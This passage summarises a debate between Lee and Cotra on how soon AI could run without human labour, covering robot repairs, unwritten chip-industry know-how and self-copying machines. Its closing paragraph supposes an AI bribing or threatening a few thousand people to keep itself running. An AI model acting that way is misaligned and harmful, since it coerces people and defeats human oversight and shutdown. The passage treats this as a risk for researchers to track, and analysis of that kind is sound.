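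Lee expects many companies to choose specialised machines instead, because a robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and lasts longer. It might do 99% of a job, with a person bringing the parts and fixing breakdowns. Such machines could increase production enormously while leaving an AI dependent on people for the last 1%.

The need for repairs would make that last dependence hard to remove. If an AI had 50 million robots and each needed two hours of human repair work a week, the repairs would take 2.5 million people working 40 hours a week. To manage with 2,500 people, the AI would need robots that could run for about 19 years between two-hour repairs, or robots that could repair one another.

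Some of the necessary knowledge is also missing from textbooks. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know settings and fixes that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this work, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by experiment.

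Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. They differ partly because Cotra takes seriously the possibility that a superintelligent AI could invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. If it could, the number of humanoids would be a poor measure of how close an AI was to surviving without people.

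For the more familiar route, Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI systems still depend on. The danger could rise well before that number reaches zero, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might be able to bribe or threaten enough of them to keep itself running.
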